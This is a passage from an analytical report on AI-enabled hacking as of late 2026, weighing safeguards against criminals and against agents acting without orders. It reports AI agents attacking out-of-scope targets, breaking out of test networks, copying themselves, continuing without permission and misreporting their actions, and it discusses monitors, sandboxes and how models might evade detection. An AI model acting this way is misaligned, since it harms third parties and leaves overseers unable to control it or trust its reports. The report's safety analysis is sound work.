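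Meserole's examples support a steady trend in finding flaws, but his most precise comparison, a forecast that Mythos only slightly beat, is about software engineering. On hacking tasks, Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well above the AI Security Institute's trend. If Meserole is right, Mythos mainly made politicians notice a change that was already under way, but if the institute's measurements are the better guide, hacking ability had also risen faster than before. In either case, a model that was very good at hacking was enough to alarm them, however it behaved.

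The first practical responses to Mythos also suggest more concern about human attackers than about autonomous agents. Meserole describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as letting trusted defenders use advanced hacking abilities to find and repair flaws sooner. This head start makes sense against human attackers who will soon have similar tools, but it does nothing about an agent that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

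Hacking may also have risen on the agenda because it is easy to score. An agent either obtains the hidden piece of data or doesn't, and a committee can understand a claim such as "the first model to finish" without explanation. This probably helps explain why hacking results reach the news so often, but it doesn't explain the rules well. Self-replication is just as easy to score, since the copy either responds or doesn't, and in 2023 Anthropic set a numerical threshold for replication and none for hacking. Replication still lost its place in the frameworks. Meserole also warned that many public hacking tests were becoming too easy to be useful for comparing the best models, so the scores were losing value as the subject gained attention.

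None of the officials or researchers quoted here says that cyber rose on the agenda because politicians find hacking easier to discuss than rogue AI, which can sound like science fiction. Dubber and Lazar come closest, since they set aside misaligned superintelligence as too vague to act on and wrote about military hacking agents instead. But they were explaining their own choice of subject, and they don't claim that politicians reasoned the same way.

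Policymakers also often referred to rogue AI directly, as in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, California's clause on evading control, the Homeland Security Secretary's remark about superintelligence, and the title of the White House accord. If embarrassment ever led politicians to talk about hacking instead of rogue AI, it had largely faded by late 2026.

A less psychological version of this explanation, that governments already had people whose job was hacking, has better support. The June hearing took place in a cybersecurity subcommittee, and Meserole advised Congress to use existing arrangements for sharing warnings about attacks because that would be faster than creating new institutions. Most governments have an obvious place to send a report that a model can break into a water company, but in 2023 and 2024 there were far fewer places to send a report that a model could copy itself onto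 rented computers.

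## Do the same safeguards serve both worries?

Some precautions against AI hacking work no matter who is behind an attack. Others stop criminals but not an agent that strays from its instructions, or the reverse. A developer or government that prepares for only one danger may leave itself open to the other, so it matters in practice which danger hacking stands for.

In the dialysis example, the supplier wants to keep out both the criminal and the hospital's ordering agent. The table compares how well ten safeguards would work against each, assuming both use a commercial model running on its developer's servers.

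| Safeguard | Against a human attacker | Against an agent nobody told to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (teaching a model to decline harmful requests) | Helps. It stops most simple requests, but an attacker can disguise what he wants, as GTG-1002 did. | Helps little. The hospital asked only for punctual deliveries, so the model has no harmful request to decline. |
| Filters on requests | Helps. They catch some of what refusal training misses. | Helps if they also check what the agent does and nobody has switched them off. |
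| Vetted access for security professionals | Helps. A criminal must pass as a professional or take over a professional's account. | Does nothing by itself. An honest user's agent can overstep too, and a vetted user's agent has fewer filters. |
| Account bans | Helps for a while. The attacker can open another account or change to an open-weight model. | Helps once somebody notices, because the agent loses its model. Bans do nothing about agents inside the developer's own systems. |
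| Protection of model weights | Helps. A thief who has the weights can remove the other safeguards. | Helps little against a break-in, but makes it harder for the agent to copy itself. |
| Network isolation | Does nothing. A criminal has no reason to isolate his own agent. | Helps a great deal in tests and training, but less in ordinary work, where an agent has to reach other systems. |
| Monitoring of agents | Helps. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 by its activity. | Helps if somebody acts on the alarm in time. |
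| Patching of software | Helps. The attacker loses one way in, but can still steal a password or deceive an employee. | Helps equally, for the same reason. |
| Incident reporting | Helps. Other targets learn what to look for. | Helps. Victims learn whose agent it was, and developers learn what to correct. |
| Checks by computing providers | Helps little. Criminals can use stolen identities or stolen machines. | Helps. Agents failed the identity check in RepliBench, but some services ask for less. |

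Vetted access and network isolation differ most in how well they address the two worries. Vetting gives a developer information about the person using the agent, while isolation limits what the agent can reach, whoever runs it. Patching comes closest to addressing both equally, because neither a person nor an agent can exploit a repaired flaw.

There is little evidence on computing providers. OpenAI (2026) reports that during AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside internet companies. A provider's check therefore works only if it requires something an agent cannot supply.

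### The two Astra decisions

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the strongest hacking features of GPT-6 Astra would go first to a small group of testers. It had just rated the model "Critical" for hacking. A spokesperson told reporters that the company wanted to help firms prevent attacks without empowering attackers (Fortune, 2026). This restriction addresses misuse, because fewer people can ask the model for an attack and OpenAI knows who they are.

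For everyone else, OpenAI relied on refusals and filters. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, but even a high refusal rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying.

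Limiting access does not change how the model behaves for the people who have it. Suppose the hospital hires a vetted security firm to test the hospital's network with Astra. The firm means no harm, but the agent might continue into the supplier's network. OpenAI treated this as a separate route to harm. It trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope and added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

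The two models ranked the other way round in AISI's simulation, where Astra completed far more unrequested attacks. GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs Astra carried on even though its instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes recognised that an action was forbidden and then found a reason to go ahead.

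Neither test used the normal safeguards, so filters don't explain the disagreement. Astra's greater skill may explain some of it, since AISI counted completed attacks. OpenAI also built its test around an incident it already knew about, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of trap without learning the general rule. AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. Until someone resolves the disagreement, OpenAI's result of zero is weak evidence that Astra will stay in scope elsewhere, so the monitors matter more.

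Later in September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its actions.

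Those faults don't require any hacking, and vetting users would not have fixed them, because a security professional whom OpenAI had checked would have received the same unreliable agent as anyone else. Mint also reports that the model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of the July attack to be highly persistent.

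If OpenAI had instead given GPT-6.1 Astra to a small vetted group, fewer agents could have gone rogue, but each would have been just as likely to. If it had shelved GPT-6 Astra, it would have kept the model from both criminals and defenders. Shelving would not have eliminated the risk of rogue agents either, because the model would still exist inside the company, as the one behind most of the July attack did, and only OpenAI's internal controls protect outsiders from a model like that.

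In November, OpenAI tried to deal with both dangers in one product. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a hacking model for selected security professionals, trained to stay within the scope they set. Users face extra identity checks, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The model's training also included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so good behaviour in similar simulations would now be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

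### Tests that need the safeguards off

To measure how much a model could help a criminal, testers have to assume that he will get past its refusals and filters. They switch the filters off because otherwise a low score might show only that the filters work. But this also removes some of the protection against the agent itself. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its customers' models at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

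AISI had gone further to make its July test realistic. Its *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with the open internet available and some filters disabled. The agents could download tools, as a real attacker would. Their instructions named the networks they could attack, but OpenAI reports that nobody had told them how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI considers this a possible cause of what followed.

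The testing company Irregular meant to keep its tests offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. One OpenAI model then broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Clearer instructions might have helped in AISI's case but not in Irregular's, where the instructions were wrong.

Testers need to turn off refusal training and filters on hacking requests, because these lower a model's score. They can keep isolation and a monitor that halts actions outside the test, because these still let the agent attack the practice target. Some conflict remains. An isolated agent can't fetch new tools, so its score may understate what a criminal with internet access could do, and a monitor may interrupt legitimate attempts.

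AISI's experience also shows the importance of detecting problems quickly. The test began on 25 July, and AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. OpenAI says AISI contained the activity within about an hour, so nearly all the delay came before detection.

### What changed after the break-ins

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI strengthened the sandboxes in its research systems, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and arranged its networks so that one compromised service should not give access to the internet. It also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

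OpenAI's biggest change to monitoring was to expand its coverage. The company had concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest and had not monitored every training run or test that used tools. After July, it required monitoring for all such training and testing with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so a developer has a financial reason to monitor less.

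OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The escape of 20 September was an early test of this system. Mint reports that the alarm came after 15 minutes. But if it was of the most serious kind, staff took far longer to stop the run than the rule allowed.

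Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also stopped its higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitoring filter for that training, designed so that the model would not learn to evade it. Penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to avoid detection.

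Anthropic blamed both security failures and the models, which it said had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this serious. It has added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which tests whether a model will accept failure.

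AISI promised real-time monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions and finer control over what its practice networks can reach, according to the technology site Noqta. With these changes, AISI can still test what a criminal could do, with added protection against the agent.

Researchers disagree about how far better containment can go. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think talk of models "going rogue" distracts from human failures. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the July agents did what they had been instructed to do, within limits that nobody had reliably enforced. On this view, any organisation can practise containment. They are right about enforcement, but the agents knew that their instructions prohibited what they did.

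In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle". She argues that a developer can strengthen its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable six months later and will look for new holes if they have the same motives. Isolation would still give developers time to find out why the agents behave this way, which is a good reason to do both.

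METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that the researchers would need to run the models involved and search the training data. METR could do little of this in July 2026. It had already documented 44 incidents at leading developers in a report published that May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

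### Models anyone can download

Most of the safeguards in the table depend on the developer's control of the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor every user, ban accounts, run filters or withdraw the model, and that users can often reverse refusal training easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused, but this was no real obstacle.

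A developer could try keeping hacking material out of the training data. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that this would not work, because many attacks depend on general reasoning about software. They do not test their case against model safeguards with an experiment, but it is strong for open-weight models, because an attacker can work in private, with no time limit, to remove any remaining safeguards.

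Restricting the best models therefore delays the spread of their abilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged after the July attack that developers' restrictions still mattered because open-weight models lacked the necessary skill. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American assessment that month, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step company attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

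A test in November suggests a smaller gap. The evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol reached about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where GPT-6 Sol reached 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. But each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker with many possible victims may prefer the cheaper model.

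Developers lose less control over open-weight models when the danger is an agent acting without orders. The hospital does not want to remove the safeguards from its ordering agent, so any restraint the developer trained into the model remains. The hospital can also isolate the agent, limit its passwords and monitor it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user and similarly advises setting explicit limits. But every hospital must now do this work itself, which one developer used to do for all its customers.

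Neither arrangement covers an agent that keeps running after police arrest its criminal owner. If it runs on an open-weight model, the owner has probably removed the model's refusals, no company can ban its account, and nobody is monitoring it. The remaining safeguards are patching, reports from victims, and the vigilance of whoever owns the machines it uses.

### Early access for defenders

Because open-weight models catch up within months, security teams want the best closed models first. Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for them, has had some encouraging results. The EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws, and the software's makers have published fixes for all of them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. In a wider European review using several models, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed.

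Hugging Face's experience in July is an unusually direct argument for access. When its staff used American models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards got in the way, so they turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The safeguards were meant to stop criminals, though no criminal had ordered this attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders have met high refusal rates.

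The level of access greatly affects what defenders can do. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, gives them general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them specialised hacking models. On a set of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95%, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers complain Blue leaves them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

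The first reason for caution is who benefits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American firms. According to a paper summarised in a post that Mediafax reproduces, those firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than before, measured against 267 Chinese firms without access. The gain was only about 40% when compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have been the firms readiest to use the model. The paper counted disclosures, not repairs, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

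Wider access also means more agents with fewer filters, and any of them could overstep. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build hacking agents, confine them to audited practice networks, and pass what they learn to agents that can only defend. The paper came out in February 2026, before agents broke out of several such networks, so defenders would need stronger confinement than OpenAI and AISI had that summer. Developers are not neutral judges of the trade-off, since Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

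Governments can also restrict AI models too broadly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. The restriction kept the models from criminals for a while, but also from allied governments and companies that had been using them.

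CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends combining vetted access with faster repairs and a national system for tracking break-ins. It also supports a 30-day government review of models before release, to check for dangerous skills and for misaligned behaviour, such as a model copying itself to other servers. Much of the benefit would still depend on small organisations that never appear on a list of trusted defenders. The dialysis supplier would be safer only if its software vendors had access, found and repaired the flaws in its order system, and somebody at the supplier then installed the update.
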